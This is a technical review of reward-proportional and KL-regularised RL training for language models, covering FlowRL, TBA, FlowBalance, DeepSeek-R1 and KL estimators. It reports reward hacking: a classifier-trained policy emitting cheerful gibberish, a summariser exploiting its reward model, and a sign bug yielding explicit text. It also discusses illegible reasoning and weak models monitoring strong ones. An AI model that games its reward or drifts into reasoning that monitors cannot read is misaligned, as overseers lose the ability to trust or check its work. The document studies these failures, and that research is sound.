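Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, applied the loss to more typical reward-driven training. Their weight is π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ), where the reward comes from a learned model or a check of the final answer. They justify the reference model by arguing that policies which only maximise a learned reward are prone to exploit its errors. Because the loss tolerates old samples, their system, TBA, can have several processors generate responses with slightly outdated copies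 of the policy while another trains continuously on the stored results. This tolerance is limited, and in one summarisation test, reducing the chance of choosing a recent sample from 50% to 40% cut the win rate from 82% to 67%.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and measured win rates with a separate, larger reward model. They used a perplexity score as a stand-in for KL divergence from the reference model. With a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, TBA reached a win rate of 86% at a perplexity score of 1.13, while PPO reached 86% at 1.14. RLOO and online DPO also scored 1.13, with win rates of 82% and 85%. The similarity between TBA and PPO is expected, since their optima have the same form. TBA's clear advantage was speed, as it trained about five times as fast as an asynchronous version of online DPO.

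In TBA, more reward generally came with more drift, as longer training tended to raise both the win rate and the perplexity score. In these runs, β fell from 1 to 0.05, so λ rose from 1 to 20. Lowering β more slowly for a 2.8-billion-parameter model reduced both the win rate and the perplexity score.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, TBA raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 40.3% to 54.6%. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct, and the reference model had much less weight, with β ending at 0.004 (λ = 250). A smaller final β tended to improve accuracy, but training became unstable at around 0.003. The reference term therefore seems to have helped keep training stable even with a verifiable reward, but Bartoldson and colleagues did not measure whether the solutions became less coherent.

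A λ of 250 is less extreme than it sounds because it applies to the log-probability of the whole response. At the optimum, ln(π/π_ref) is 250 nats higher for a correct solution than for a wrong one, which averages 2.5 nats per token for solutions of 100 tokens.

### FlowRL's "prior constraint"

Zhu and colleagues present FlowRL as matching the reward distribution instead of maximising reward. They first define the target as exp(λr)/Z, without a reference model, and show that trajectory balance has the same expected gradient as minimising the reverse KL divergence to this target. Before any training, they multiply the target by π_ref as a "prior constraint", citing earlier GFlowNet work that did the same, so the target they train on differs from the one that motivates the method.

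In an appendix, they describe the resulting objective as a sum of reward, entropy and the expected log-probability under the reference model, apart from a normalising term. They emphasise that the method maximises both reward and entropy. But the entropy and the reference term combine into something familiar:

E[ ln π_ref(y) ] + entropy(π) = −KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Before further modifications, FlowRL's objective is therefore λ × E[r] − KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the standard penalised objective divided by β.

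The modifications address long responses and old samples. For a response of L tokens, the final loss is

w × ( ln Z(x) + (1/L) × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − λ × r̂(x, y) )²

Here r̂ is the reward normalised within the group, as in GRPO. A small network predicts ln Z(x) from the prompt. The factor w is a clipped ratio of π to π_old that corrects for slightly outdated samples, and training treats it as a constant. Zhu and colleagues set λ to 15.

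The FlowRL paper compared its method with three reward-maximising methods, using Qwen2.5 models for maths and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for code. GPT-4o-mini and human evaluators also rated how varied the approaches were among 16 solutions to the same competition problem.

| | Maths accuracy, 32B | Maths accuracy, 7B | Codeforces rating | Variety, GPT-4o-mini (1–5) | Variety, humans (1–3) |
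| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlowRL | 48.4% | 35.6% | 1549 | 2.28 | 2.45 |
| PPO | 43.3% | 32.0% | 1403 | 1.31 | 1.67 |
| GRPO | 38.3% | 32.5% | 1314 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| REINFORCE++ | 27.1% | 31.5% | 1208 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

The maths figures are averages over six benchmarks, and FlowRL did not score highest on all of them. On AMC 2023, for instance, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.5% with FlowRL and 66.7% with REINFORCE++. The variety ratings are good evidence of greater diversity, and the two kinds of judge ranked the methods in the same order. But neither rated how readable each solution was.

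The paper's opening illustration labels FlowRL with a KL divergence of 0.11 and the reward-maximising methods with 8.68. Zhu and colleagues never define these numbers, but they presumably measure distance from the full reward distribution, since the caption is about matching that distribution. They are not evidence that FlowRL stays closer to the reference model than GRPO does.

Zhu and colleagues also ran ablations of FlowRL, removing the factor w, the learned partition function and the division by L one at a time, and they tried four values of λ. None of these runs removed the reference model, so we do not know whether FlowRL's text would stay coherent without it.

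One ablation shows that a reference model in the loss is not enough to keep training stable. The run kept the reference model in the loss throughout but removed the division by L. Its average response grew to 1,827 tokens by step 10, then shrank to 9 tokens by step 50, too short for a worked solution.

### The effect of length normalisation

Zhu and colleagues divide by L because a log-probability summed over thousands of tokens can produce enormous gradients. The division also changes the target, though. The loss is now zero when

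ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) = L × ( λ × r̂(y) − ln Z )

If half of the responses in a group are correct, r̂ is +1 for the correct ones and −1 for the wrong ones. With λ = 15, the log-ratio of a correct response should exceed that of an equally long wrong response by 30 nats per token. For responses of 1,000 tokens, the total difference is 30,000 nats, compared with 30 nats without the division by length, so the effective weight on reward is 15,000 instead of 15.

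No realistic policy could satisfy this condition. A token's probability cannot exceed 1, so a correct response's log-probability can rise only from its value under the reference model to zero, which is often less than a nat per token. Nearly all of the difference would have to come from making wrong responses less likely, by a factor of more than a trillion per token. But wrong solutions share most of their vocabulary and many of their steps with correct ones.

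The required difference also depends on the other responses in the group, so FlowRL has no fixed target for a prompt. If only one of eight responses is correct, its normalised reward is 2.65 and the others get −0.38, which raises the difference to 45 nats per token.

*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that also divides by length, and calls this a mild approximation whose effect vanishes when responses have similar lengths. Similar lengths prevent a bias between long and short responses, but the factor of L still multiplies the weight on reward.

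The reference model still affects the optimum. Among correct responses of the same length, which earn equal reward, it makes clear text more likely, much as it does under a pass/fail reward with a very small β. However, the loss pulls the policy towards this optimum almost entirely through the reward.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the reference term is zero for every response. Suppose the policy later drifts by an average of 0.05 nats per token. The reference term then contributes 0.05 to the gap, while the reward contributes plus or minus 15, so the update is nearly the same as it would be without a reference model.

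By this measure, FlowRL's constraint is not unusually weak. Relative to the normalised reward, a nat of average drift per token has a weight of 1/15, or about 0.067, while Shao and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.04 for GRPO's penalty. But GRPO penalises each token for its own drift, whereas FlowRL first averages drift over the response. If the policy makes one bizarre token 10 nats more likely than the reference model does, the average drift over a 2,000-token response rises by only 0.005. Without the division by response length L, that token would add the full 10 nats to the gap.

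Length normalisation, which averages the log-probability over tokens, matters more when rewards are graded, because nonsense can then outscore good text. The string that Kwa and colleagues found has a log-probability of about −1,340, or roughly −10 per token if it has the full 133 tokens. With λ = 15 and no length normalisation, its normalised reward would have to be about 89 higher than that of ordinary text to offset its low log-probability, but two normalised rewards in a group of eight can never differ by more than 4. With length normalisation, a difference of about 0.67 would be enough.

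These conclusions are inferred from the formula, and Zhu and colleagues did not test them. If they are right, FlowRL's text stays coherent mainly for reasons other than the reference term. The model starts out fluent, the learning rate is only one millionth, the importance weights are clipped, and the policy learns from samples that it would plausibly write anyway. A direct test would be to repeat a FlowRL run without the reference term and check the text as well as the accuracy.

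### FlowBalance

A more recent paper, *FlowBalance* (Huang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026), gives the reference model an explicit role in its target. The reference model is a fixed copy of the initial checkpoint that "controls support and drift". Since a standard language model gives every string a nonzero probability, the control of drift is the part that matters for coherence.

The target is π_ref × exp(E/τ), where τ is a temperature and the score E combines two signals. The first is whether the final answer is correct, normalised within the group as in GRPO. The second comes from a frozen copy of the current policy, which is given extra information such as a worked solution and then rescores the tokens of each sampled response. If the response becomes more probable with this information, its score rises when the answer is correct and falls when the answer is wrong, so that the policy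 does not learn from convincing mistakes.

FlowBalance averages the hindsight signal over the tokens, but its stated loss uses the log-ratio of the whole response without dividing by the response length L. If the correctness signal had a weight of 15 after dividing by τ, it would separate correct and wrong responses with normalised rewards of +1 and −1 by 30 nats in total, rather than 30 nats per token. The reference model would therefore have far more influence than in FlowRL.

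FlowBalance averaged 67.7% on four maths benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 71.1% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These scores were 1.7 and 2.0 percentage points higher than FlowRL's, and 2.6 and 2.4 points higher than GRPO's. In a separate test with one random seed, a language model classified the strategies in correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The chance that two randomly chosen solutions used different strategies (Simpson diversity) was 0.22 for FlowBalance and 0.10 for GRPO. FlowBalance differs from FlowRL in both its reward signal and its treatment of length, so these gains cannot be attributed to the stronger reference term alone.

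## When the reward itself keeps text coherent

One premise of the argument that reward-proportional training needs a reference model is that the reward does not make incoherent text unlikely enough. Whether this is true depends on the reward. A sentiment classifier, a model of human preferences and a program that checks answers would score the same garbled paragraph very differently. Researchers have trained policies on all three with a weak KL penalty or none. Most of these runs maximised reward rather than using reward-proportional training, but their outputs still show how well each kind of reward keeps text coherent.

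### A classifier that favours gibberish

The simplest test is the book-continuation experiment of Ziegler and colleagues, in which the reward was the log-odds that the text was positive, according to a classifier of Amazon reviews. Without a KL penalty, the policy gave the same continuation to a passage about love, an argument about clothes and a conversation about an exploded aircraft: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average score was about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

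The classifier had learned to separate positive reviews from negative ones and had no category for text that was neither, so it scored a string of cheerful fragments as extremely positive.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, with a target of 30 nats. That corresponds to about 10 trillion equally likely continuations, or 3.5 choices for each of the 24 tokens in a continuation. The continuations varied, but a typical one read "initially initiallyprisingly easilyprisingly Liam! Love this ride instantly tightly", and the average score was the same. A useful reference model has to give some strings higher probability than others, but the bonus works like one that gives all strings equal probability, so it restored some diversity but no coherence.

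### Fluent text from a reversed reward

In the same project, a bug flipped the sign of the reward, and the policy began optimising for the text that people liked least. Ziegler and colleagues would normally have expected gibberish, but the output was fluent because the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty.

At first sight, a flipped penalty should make things worse. The algebra shows why it helped. The penalised reward of a response is

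r − β × ln( π/π_ref )

Reversing the sign of the whole expression gives −r + β × ln( π/π_ref ), which pays the policy for moving away from natural language. If the sign of the penalty inside the expression is also wrong, the two errors cancel for that term and leave

−r − β × ln( π/π_ref )

Ziegler and colleagues do not state these steps, but this reading fits their description of a model that sought negative sentiment "while still regularizing towards natural language". The target distribution is then π_ref × exp(−r/β), or natural text with the lowest possible ratings. Human labellers were told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out when training had finished.

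The case suggests that a KL penalty can keep text fluent even when the reward points in the wrong direction. The evidence is weaker than it looks because there was no matching run without the penalty. The reward may also have helped keep the text fluent, since people can only recognise a passage as explicit if they can more or less read it.

### Rewards that cover the whole text

In those style tasks, people judged only how positive or descriptive a continuation was. A reward model can protect coherence better if people judge the text as a whole. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Labellers chose the better of two summaries, and the reward model learned from their choices. The researchers justified their KL penalty with two of Ziegler and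 colleagues' reasons, keeping outputs varied and keeping reward scores valid, but left out coherence.

They also tested their reward models on pairs of texts in which one was clearly worse. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the better text higher. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Better text | Worse text | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
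| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Title of the post | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | Same title, repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |

The reward models judged content reliably but form much less reliably. The larger one hardly penalised repetition, perhaps because both models were biased towards longer summaries.

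A summarisation policy trained too hard against an earlier reward model also kept the content of the posts, which the reward depended on, but lost correct spelling and grammar. It had drifted 250 nats from its starting point, or more than 5 nats per token for a 48-token summary. For a user's complaint that the landlord would not repair a fridge, the summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Nearly every summary followed this template and ended with a misspelt plea for help, but Stiennon and colleagues point out that a reader can still tell what each post was about.

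A reference model can rule out text that almost nobody would write, but its probabilities are a poor guide to quality among fluent summaries. When labellers compared two summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter trained policy, they preferred the one with the higher probability under the supervised model of that size only 47% of the time. The reward model agreed with the labellers 62% of the time.

### Maximising a reward and matching a distribution

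*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) compared four ways of training GPT-2 on pass/fail rewards. Across 17 experiments, a text earned a reward of 1 for containing a certain word (such as "Paris"), containing any word from a topic list, or receiving a certain label from a classifier.

The first method, REINFORCE, maximised this reward alone. The second also used REINFORCE but multiplied the reward by the text's probability under the original GPT-2. The third was PPO with a KL penalty, as in Ziegler and colleagues' work. The fourth was the paper's own method, distributional control, which tries to match the target distribution π_ref(y) × r(y) / Z, which is GPT-2 restricted to texts that pass.

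To reach that target, their algorithm draws texts from a proposal distribution, which is GPT-2 at first and later an improved policy. It multiplies each text's gradient by the ratio of its target weight to its probability under the proposal. Passing texts therefore get more weight if the proposal produces them too rarely, and failing texts get none. This minimises the forward KL divergence, from the target to the policy, unlike the GFlowNet losses used on the policy's own samples.

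The table shows samples from the experiment that rewarded a "very positive" label.

| Method | Sample | Copies in 10,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE | "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance" | 1 |
| REINFORCE, reward multiplied by likelihood | "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" | 10,000 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | The same sentence about journalism | 4,418 |
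| Distributional control | "This book is incredibly rich, entertaining, and extremely enjoyable" | 1 |

Plain REINFORCE reached the maximum reward very early, drifted far from GPT-2 and repeated words within a text. With the KL penalty, the text was fluent, but two sentences made up about 80% of the samples. Across the 17 experiments, distributional control stayed closest to GPT-2 and produced the most varied text.

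The second and fourth methods make the most useful comparison because they use the same weight, π_ref(y) × r(y). Neither subtracts a KL penalty, but both produced fluent text because an incoherent string has a tiny weight. In this experiment, diversity depended on how the policy used the weight. The policy that maximised it wrote the same sentence every time, while the policy that sampled in proportion to it kept its variety. The reference model's likelihood protected coherence in every method tested whose objective included it.

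When training stopped after 30,000 steps, some texts generated under distributional control still failed the test, and the KL-penalised policy earned slightly more reward. The method also fell short of other targets. When Khalifa and colleagues aimed for half of all generated biographies to be about women, the share rose from 7.4% to about 36%.

### What a checker tests

Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on verifiable rewards, which are harder to satisfy with gibberish than the classifiers, preference models and word lists discussed so far. A learned reward model gives every string some score, so a policy can keep raising its reward by finding nonsense that scores higher. A checker gives nearly all nonsense a score of exactly 0, so the policy has almost no higher-scoring nonsense to find. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a policy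 that wrote random words and then guessed would be right about once in a thousand attempts.

But the checker usually reads only the answer. Split a response into the reasoning z and the answer that follows it. The expected reward is then

Σ π(z | x) × π(correct answer | x, z)

where the sum runs over all possible reasoning texts. The value of a reasoning text is therefore the chance that the policy gives the correct answer after it. The reasoning has to be useful to the policy itself, but no person needs to understand it. If clear English leads to the correct answer 80% of the time and a jumble of English and Chinese does so 82% of the time, training favours the jumble.

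How much of a response the check covers varies by task:

- For a multiple-choice question with four options, a guess after meaningless reasoning still earns a quarter of the full reward on average.
- For a program, one misplaced bracket can make every test fail, but the comments can contain anything.
- For an agent that works with software tools, every command has to be valid, while the reasoning between commands remains free. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an openly released Chinese model, describes training on long interactions of this general kind.

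The gap matters more for reward-proportional training without a reference model, because that training's target makes all top-scoring strings equally likely. If the reward depends only on the answer, the reasoning in nearly all of those strings is random tokens, and a larger λ does not favour readable reasoning. A real policy could not match this target on hard problems, because it needs usable reasoning to find the answer. That need would preserve some structure in the text, though not necessarily one that people can follow.

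### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek tested this on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO for 10,400 steps, starting from a base model that had not been fine-tuned on example conversations. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer appeared between the required tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one response.

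This happened even though the researchers used a KL penalty throughout. The settings suggest several reasons why it did not help. One is that the coefficient β was only 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*. If the reference model gives the first Chinese word in an English text a probability of one in a thousand, and the policy raises this to nearly 1, the log-ratio is about 7 nats and the penalty is less than 0.01. By comparison, the advantages of correct and wrong responses differ by 2 when half the group is correct.

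Switching languages also raises the KL penalty only once, because after one Chinese sentence, a reference model trained on Chinese no longer gives a second one a low probability. DeepSeek's base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text, which the researchers name as a possible cause of the language mixing.

Finally, the researchers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, because a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps and they wanted to leave it room to explore. Suppose 1% of responses mix languages at first, and this share grows by 15% (from 1% to 1.15%, for example) in each of the 26 periods of 400 steps, ending at 38%. If we count only whether a response mixes languages, the divergence from the original model reaches about 1.1 nats, but the divergence from the latest reference model never exceeds 0.006. Even a strong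 penalty would hardly discourage such slow change. When texts earn equal reward, a tiny penalty can steer the policy towards those the reference model favours, but here the reference model had drifted too.

Telling which of these reasons mattered most would require runs with a fixed reference model and a larger β. In any case, the policy never produced the kind of gibberish that the sentiment classifier rewarded, and it still reasoned well enough to solve most of the AIME problems.

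### A reward for staying in one language

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. Before GRPO normalises the rewards, a 1,000-word solution with 100 words in the wrong language loses 0.1, compared with 1 for a wrong answer. That 0.1 loss is more than ten times the KL penalty for the language switch in the example above.

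They tested the new reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency stayed stable with the reward but gradually worsened without it, even though the model had started from readable examples. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. They accepted this drop because people prefer readable reasoning.

The measure is narrow, since a list of random English words would get the maximum score. It works as a supplement to the answer check, which such a list would almost always fail.

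The researchers also gave R1 a more readable start by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples before reinforcement learning. To make these examples, they collected R1-Zero's solutions, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and had another model rewrite them in a natural style and in the language of the question. Human annotators then checked the results. The first stage of R1's reinforcement learning used the same β and the same schedule for replacing the reference model as R1-Zero's training, so a stronger penalty cannot explain why R1 was easier to read. The reference model did differ, because it began as a readable model, but the 7-billion-parameter test suggests that a readable start was not enough on its own.

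A later stage added learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and earlier problems returned. The policy's text became incoherent at a sampling temperature of 1, so the researchers lowered it to 0.7, which makes unlikely tokens rarer. The helpfulness reward could also keep rising while performance on programming problems fell, so they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary shown to the user, so it put no direct pressure on the style of the reasoning.

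### Illegible reasoning

Mixing languages is a mild case because a bilingual reader can still follow the argument. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a stranger example from OpenAI's reasoning model o3: "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that such language is more efficient than English, because an efficient code would hardly repeat a word. On this view, the model's style drifted because nothing in training rewarded it for writing like a person.

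GRPO could plausibly cause such drift, though OpenAI's own algorithm may differ. It gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a pointless phrase in a correct solution becomes more likely along with the steps that solved the problem. If the phrase has no effect on the answer, these changes cancel on average, but with a finite number of samples some phrases will spread by chance. A KL penalty with a fixed reference model would counteract this drift, which the reward does not correct.

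The odd words could also be useful, because each additional token gives a model another round of computation before it answers, whatever the token is. One could test this by deleting or paraphrasing the strange passages and letting the model continue. If accuracy stays the same, the words were probably useless. A single quoted phrase cannot show whether the words are useful or how often such text occurs.

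Measuring legibility is harder than counting words in the wrong language. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, propose judging a strong model's reasoning by how it affects weaker models that read it. This fits practical use, since a cheap model may have to monitor a more capable one for safety, and developers often train small models on the reasoning of large ones. The measure can differ from a human reader's judgement. For example, a weak model trained on both languages might easily follow a mixture of English and Chinese but fail to follow a fluent solution that skips the difficult steps.

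### Leaving the penalty out

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual reason for a KL penalty is the risk that a policy exploits a reward model's errors. A reliable checker largely removes that risk. Omitting the penalty also saves computation, because the reference model no longer has to process every sampled response. In PPO, the penalty adds up over the tokens, and DeepSeek's researchers suspect that this can discourage the long solutions that reasoning models need.

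These arguments do not address readability. Dymetman notes that setting β to 0 can lead to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities that the new training does not exercise. Writing clear prose is one of these abilities if the checker scores only the answer.

The fact that a training recipe omits the KL penalty therefore doesn't show that text stays coherent without one. High accuracy doesn't show this either, because R1-Zero scored well even though its own developers found its reasoning hard to read. Nor does readable text from the finished model, because later steps may have repaired it. After R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's researchers sampled new solutions and discarded those with wrong answers, mixed languages or long paragraphs, which left about 600,000. They then fine-tuned on these and 200,000 other examples. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025),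 an outside study, points out that this fine-tuning started from the original base model. The finished R1 was therefore trained on the earlier policy's filtered text but did not inherit its parameters or any drift they contained.

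## How KL divergence changes during training

A training run can log the policy's KL divergence from the reference model whether or not the objective penalises it. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert notes that practitioners watch the KL curve and that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. A policy can only earn more reward by moving away from its starting point, so a rising curve is not in itself a bad sign. Judging the curve requires knowing how the training code estimated the divergence and how much movement the reward required.

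### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can sum the log-ratio over every possible response, so training code estimates the KL divergence from the responses that the policy has just written. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas, known as k1, k2 and k3. For a sampled token, let u be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Then

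k1 = −ln u

k2 = ½ × (ln u)²

k3 = u − 1 − ln u

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence. Its average is correct, but single values vary widely, and they are negative for any token that the reference model finds more likely than the policy does. k3 adds u − 1, which averages zero over the policy's own samples. The average therefore stays correct, while much of the variation cancels. k2 is never negative either, but its average is only approximately right.

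Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is 0.144 nats.

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token A (u = 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| Token B (u = 1.5) | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average over the policy's samples | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

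The noise in k1 matters most when the two models are close, as they are early in training. Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions with a true divergence of 0.005, and found that the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the divergence, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. The average of k1 over a batch can even be negative, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, so a value below zero in a log is just noise.

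k3 has a weakness of its own. If the policy's probability for a token has fallen to 0.001 while the reference model still gives it 0.5, then u is 500 and k3 is about 493, so one such token can cause a spike in the curve. k3 also needs fresh samples. According to PyTorch's documentation of its k3 function, the result no longer estimates KL divergence if the tokens came from any other model, which includes an outdated copy of the policy.

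Logs differ in their units too. Some add up the log-ratios over a response and others average them over its tokens. A drift of 0.02 nats per token is 10 nats over 500 tokens and 100 nats over 5,000, so a total can climb merely because responses get longer. (If a run replaces its reference model along the way, the curve restarts at zero each time.)

### In the reward or in the loss

PPO usually subtracts the KL estimate from the reward as a plain number, while GRPO adds it to the loss and differentiates it. Training through the reward changes how often the policy produces each token, and training through the loss changes the value of the estimate on tokens already sampled. The true gradient of the KL divergence includes both effects, so a formula that measures the divergence correctly can still push the policy in the wrong direction.

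In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the average gradient for four combinations, then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimate and place | Average effect on the policy | Training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k1 in the reward | Lowers reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | None | Often unstable |
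| k3 in the reward | Lowers reverse KL but raises forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Lowers forward KL, token by token | Stable, with lower scores |

With k1 in the loss, every sampled token gets the same downward push. Probabilities must sum to 1, so these pushes cancel on average and leave only noise. For Llama, this noise destabilised training at every β except 0.1. Training was more stable for Qwen, but all its runs collapsed when the researchers took four updates per batch instead of one.

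k3 fails in the reward because it is positive for every mismatch. Take the token whose probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001. With β = 0.05, k3 subtracts about 25 from a reward that is at most 1, so the policy learns to avoid a token that the reference model favours. k1 is −6.2 for the same token, which adds 0.3 to the reward and encourages the policy to return.

GRPO usually puts the k3 estimator of KL divergence in the loss. This trained stably but scored lower than putting the k1 estimator in the reward. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored higher in relative terms by 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient because the two errors cancel. In a shorter Qwen experiment, this also did better than k3 in the loss alone.

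The choice also affects coherence, because forward KL barely reacts when a policy gives some probability to nonsense. Suppose the policy writes a stray token half the time and the reference model would write it once in a million. With k1 in the reward, the push against that token depends on the log-ratio, which is 13.1. With k3 in the loss, the corresponding factor is 1 − u, which cannot exceed 1, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*. Two runs with the same β can therefore differ greatly in how strongly they resist garbled text. Liu and colleagues also prove that k2 in the loss has the same average gradient as k1 in the reward, provided the samples come from the current policy and the formula treats the whole response as one unit.

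### How reward and KL grow together

Suppose training moves the policy's parameters a small distance s in a direction that raises expected reward. The reward then rises roughly in proportion to s. The KL divergence is zero at the start and cannot be negative, so its slope there is zero and it grows roughly in proportion to s². Reward therefore rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported this pattern in 2022 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

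The three-response example from the discussion of trajectory balance follows the rule closely. Its first update raised the share of correct responses from 40% to 51.6%, 27% of the way to the target's 83.1%. The KL divergence from the reference model reached 0.028 nats, 7% of its final value of 0.39, and the square root of 0.07 is about 0.27. The KL curve can therefore look almost flat early in training while the reward is already rising.

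The formula for the target distribution also gives the best possible exchange rate. For a small weight λ on reward, the target p\* raises expected reward by λ × σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model, and its divergence is ½ × λ² × σ². Together these give

gain in reward ≈ σ × √(2 × KL)

If rewards follow a bell curve, the formula holds for large changes as well. A gain of one standard deviation then requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats, a gain of two requires at least 2 nats, and a gain of four requires at least 8 nats. A policy that diverges much more than this for a given gain has drifted in ways that weren't needed for that gain. Ziegler and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their sentiment classifier by plotting their PPO runs against the best reward attainable at each divergence.

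### The least KL that a reward requires

With a pass-or-fail reward, a model can pass every time with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model by keeping the reference model's correct responses in their original proportions and dropping the rest. If the reference model passes with probability p, each remaining response becomes 1/p times as likely. The log-ratio is then −ln p for each of them, so the KL divergence is also −ln p.

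A proof in *RL's Razor* shows that no policy that always passes can do better. The divergence of any such policy from the reference model is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −ln p + KL(π ‖ π_pass)

where π_pass is the reference model restricted to passing responses. The first term is the price of passing. The second is drift that the reward did not demand.

| Reference model's pass rate | Least KL to pass 90% of the time | Least KL to pass always |
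| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.37 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 10% | 1.76 nats | 2.30 nats |
| 1% | 3.82 nats | 4.61 nats |
| 0.1% | 5.89 nats | 6.91 nats |

These amounts are for whole responses, so they are tiny per token. Suppose the reference model's pass rate is 10%, and a trained policy always writes the same correct solution, which the reference model would produce once in a thousand attempts. The policy's divergence is 6.9 nats, but always being correct requires only 2.3. The other 4.6 come from lost diversity. Garbled reasoning before a correct answer could produce the same excess, so KL divergence alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

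The formula has to be applied to each prompt before averaging. If the reference model passes half of the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, the minimum KL divergence is 3.5 nats, nearly all of it from the hard prompts. Applying the formula to the average pass rate of 45% would give only 0.8 nats. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME required at least about 1 nat per problem, and more if some problems were much harder than others. A real policy will usually exceed the minimum because it has to find correct solutions without a checker to filter out its mistakes.

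### Reward-proportional and reward-maximising curves

In reward-proportional training, the target determines where the KL curve should level off. In the three-response example, the target with a reference model and λ = 2 lies 0.39 nats from the reference model. Maximising reward with no penalty would favour a policy that passes every time, which lies at least 0.92 nats away. The reward-proportional target without a reference model lies 1.74 nats away, even though it still assigns 6.3% probability to the wrong answer. This distance is large mainly because the probability of the garbled response rises from 1% to 46.8%. In this case, if the curve kept rising after accuracy levelled off, that would be a sign of growing incoherence.

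If both kinds of training use the same reference model and the same λ, their KL curves should look alike, because their average updates on fresh samples agree. The nearly equal perplexity scores of Bartoldson and colleagues' trajectory-balance and PPO models fit this prediction, but single scores from trained models don't show how the models drifted during training. A proper comparison would log the same KL estimator for both methods, with the same λ and no division by response length.

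### Steering towards a chosen KL

A developer can also decide in advance where the curve should settle. The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used in some experiments compares the measured divergence with a target and adjusts β:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

Suppose the target divergence is 6 nats and the policy has reached 9. The relative error is 0.5, the limit reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%, say from 0.100 to 0.102. At 6.3 nats the error is 0.05 and β rises by only 0.5%. If the divergence stays well above the target, β doubles after about 35 adjustments. The limit stops one noisy estimate from changing the penalty abruptly, but it makes the controller slow to respond to a sudden jump in divergence.

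When a controller adjusts β to hold KL near a target, a flat KL curve shows only that the controller works. The β curve is more informative, because a β that keeps rising means that the reward is pulling the policy away from the reference model more and more strongly. Lambert reports that developers have mostly returned to a small fixed β, and that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term.

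### A run with no penalty

Lambert plots one such run, in which GRPO trained the open model OLMo-2-7B directly from its base version with a verifiable reward and β = 0. Over about a million episodes (sampled responses), the reward climbed while the divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this "a healthy shape".

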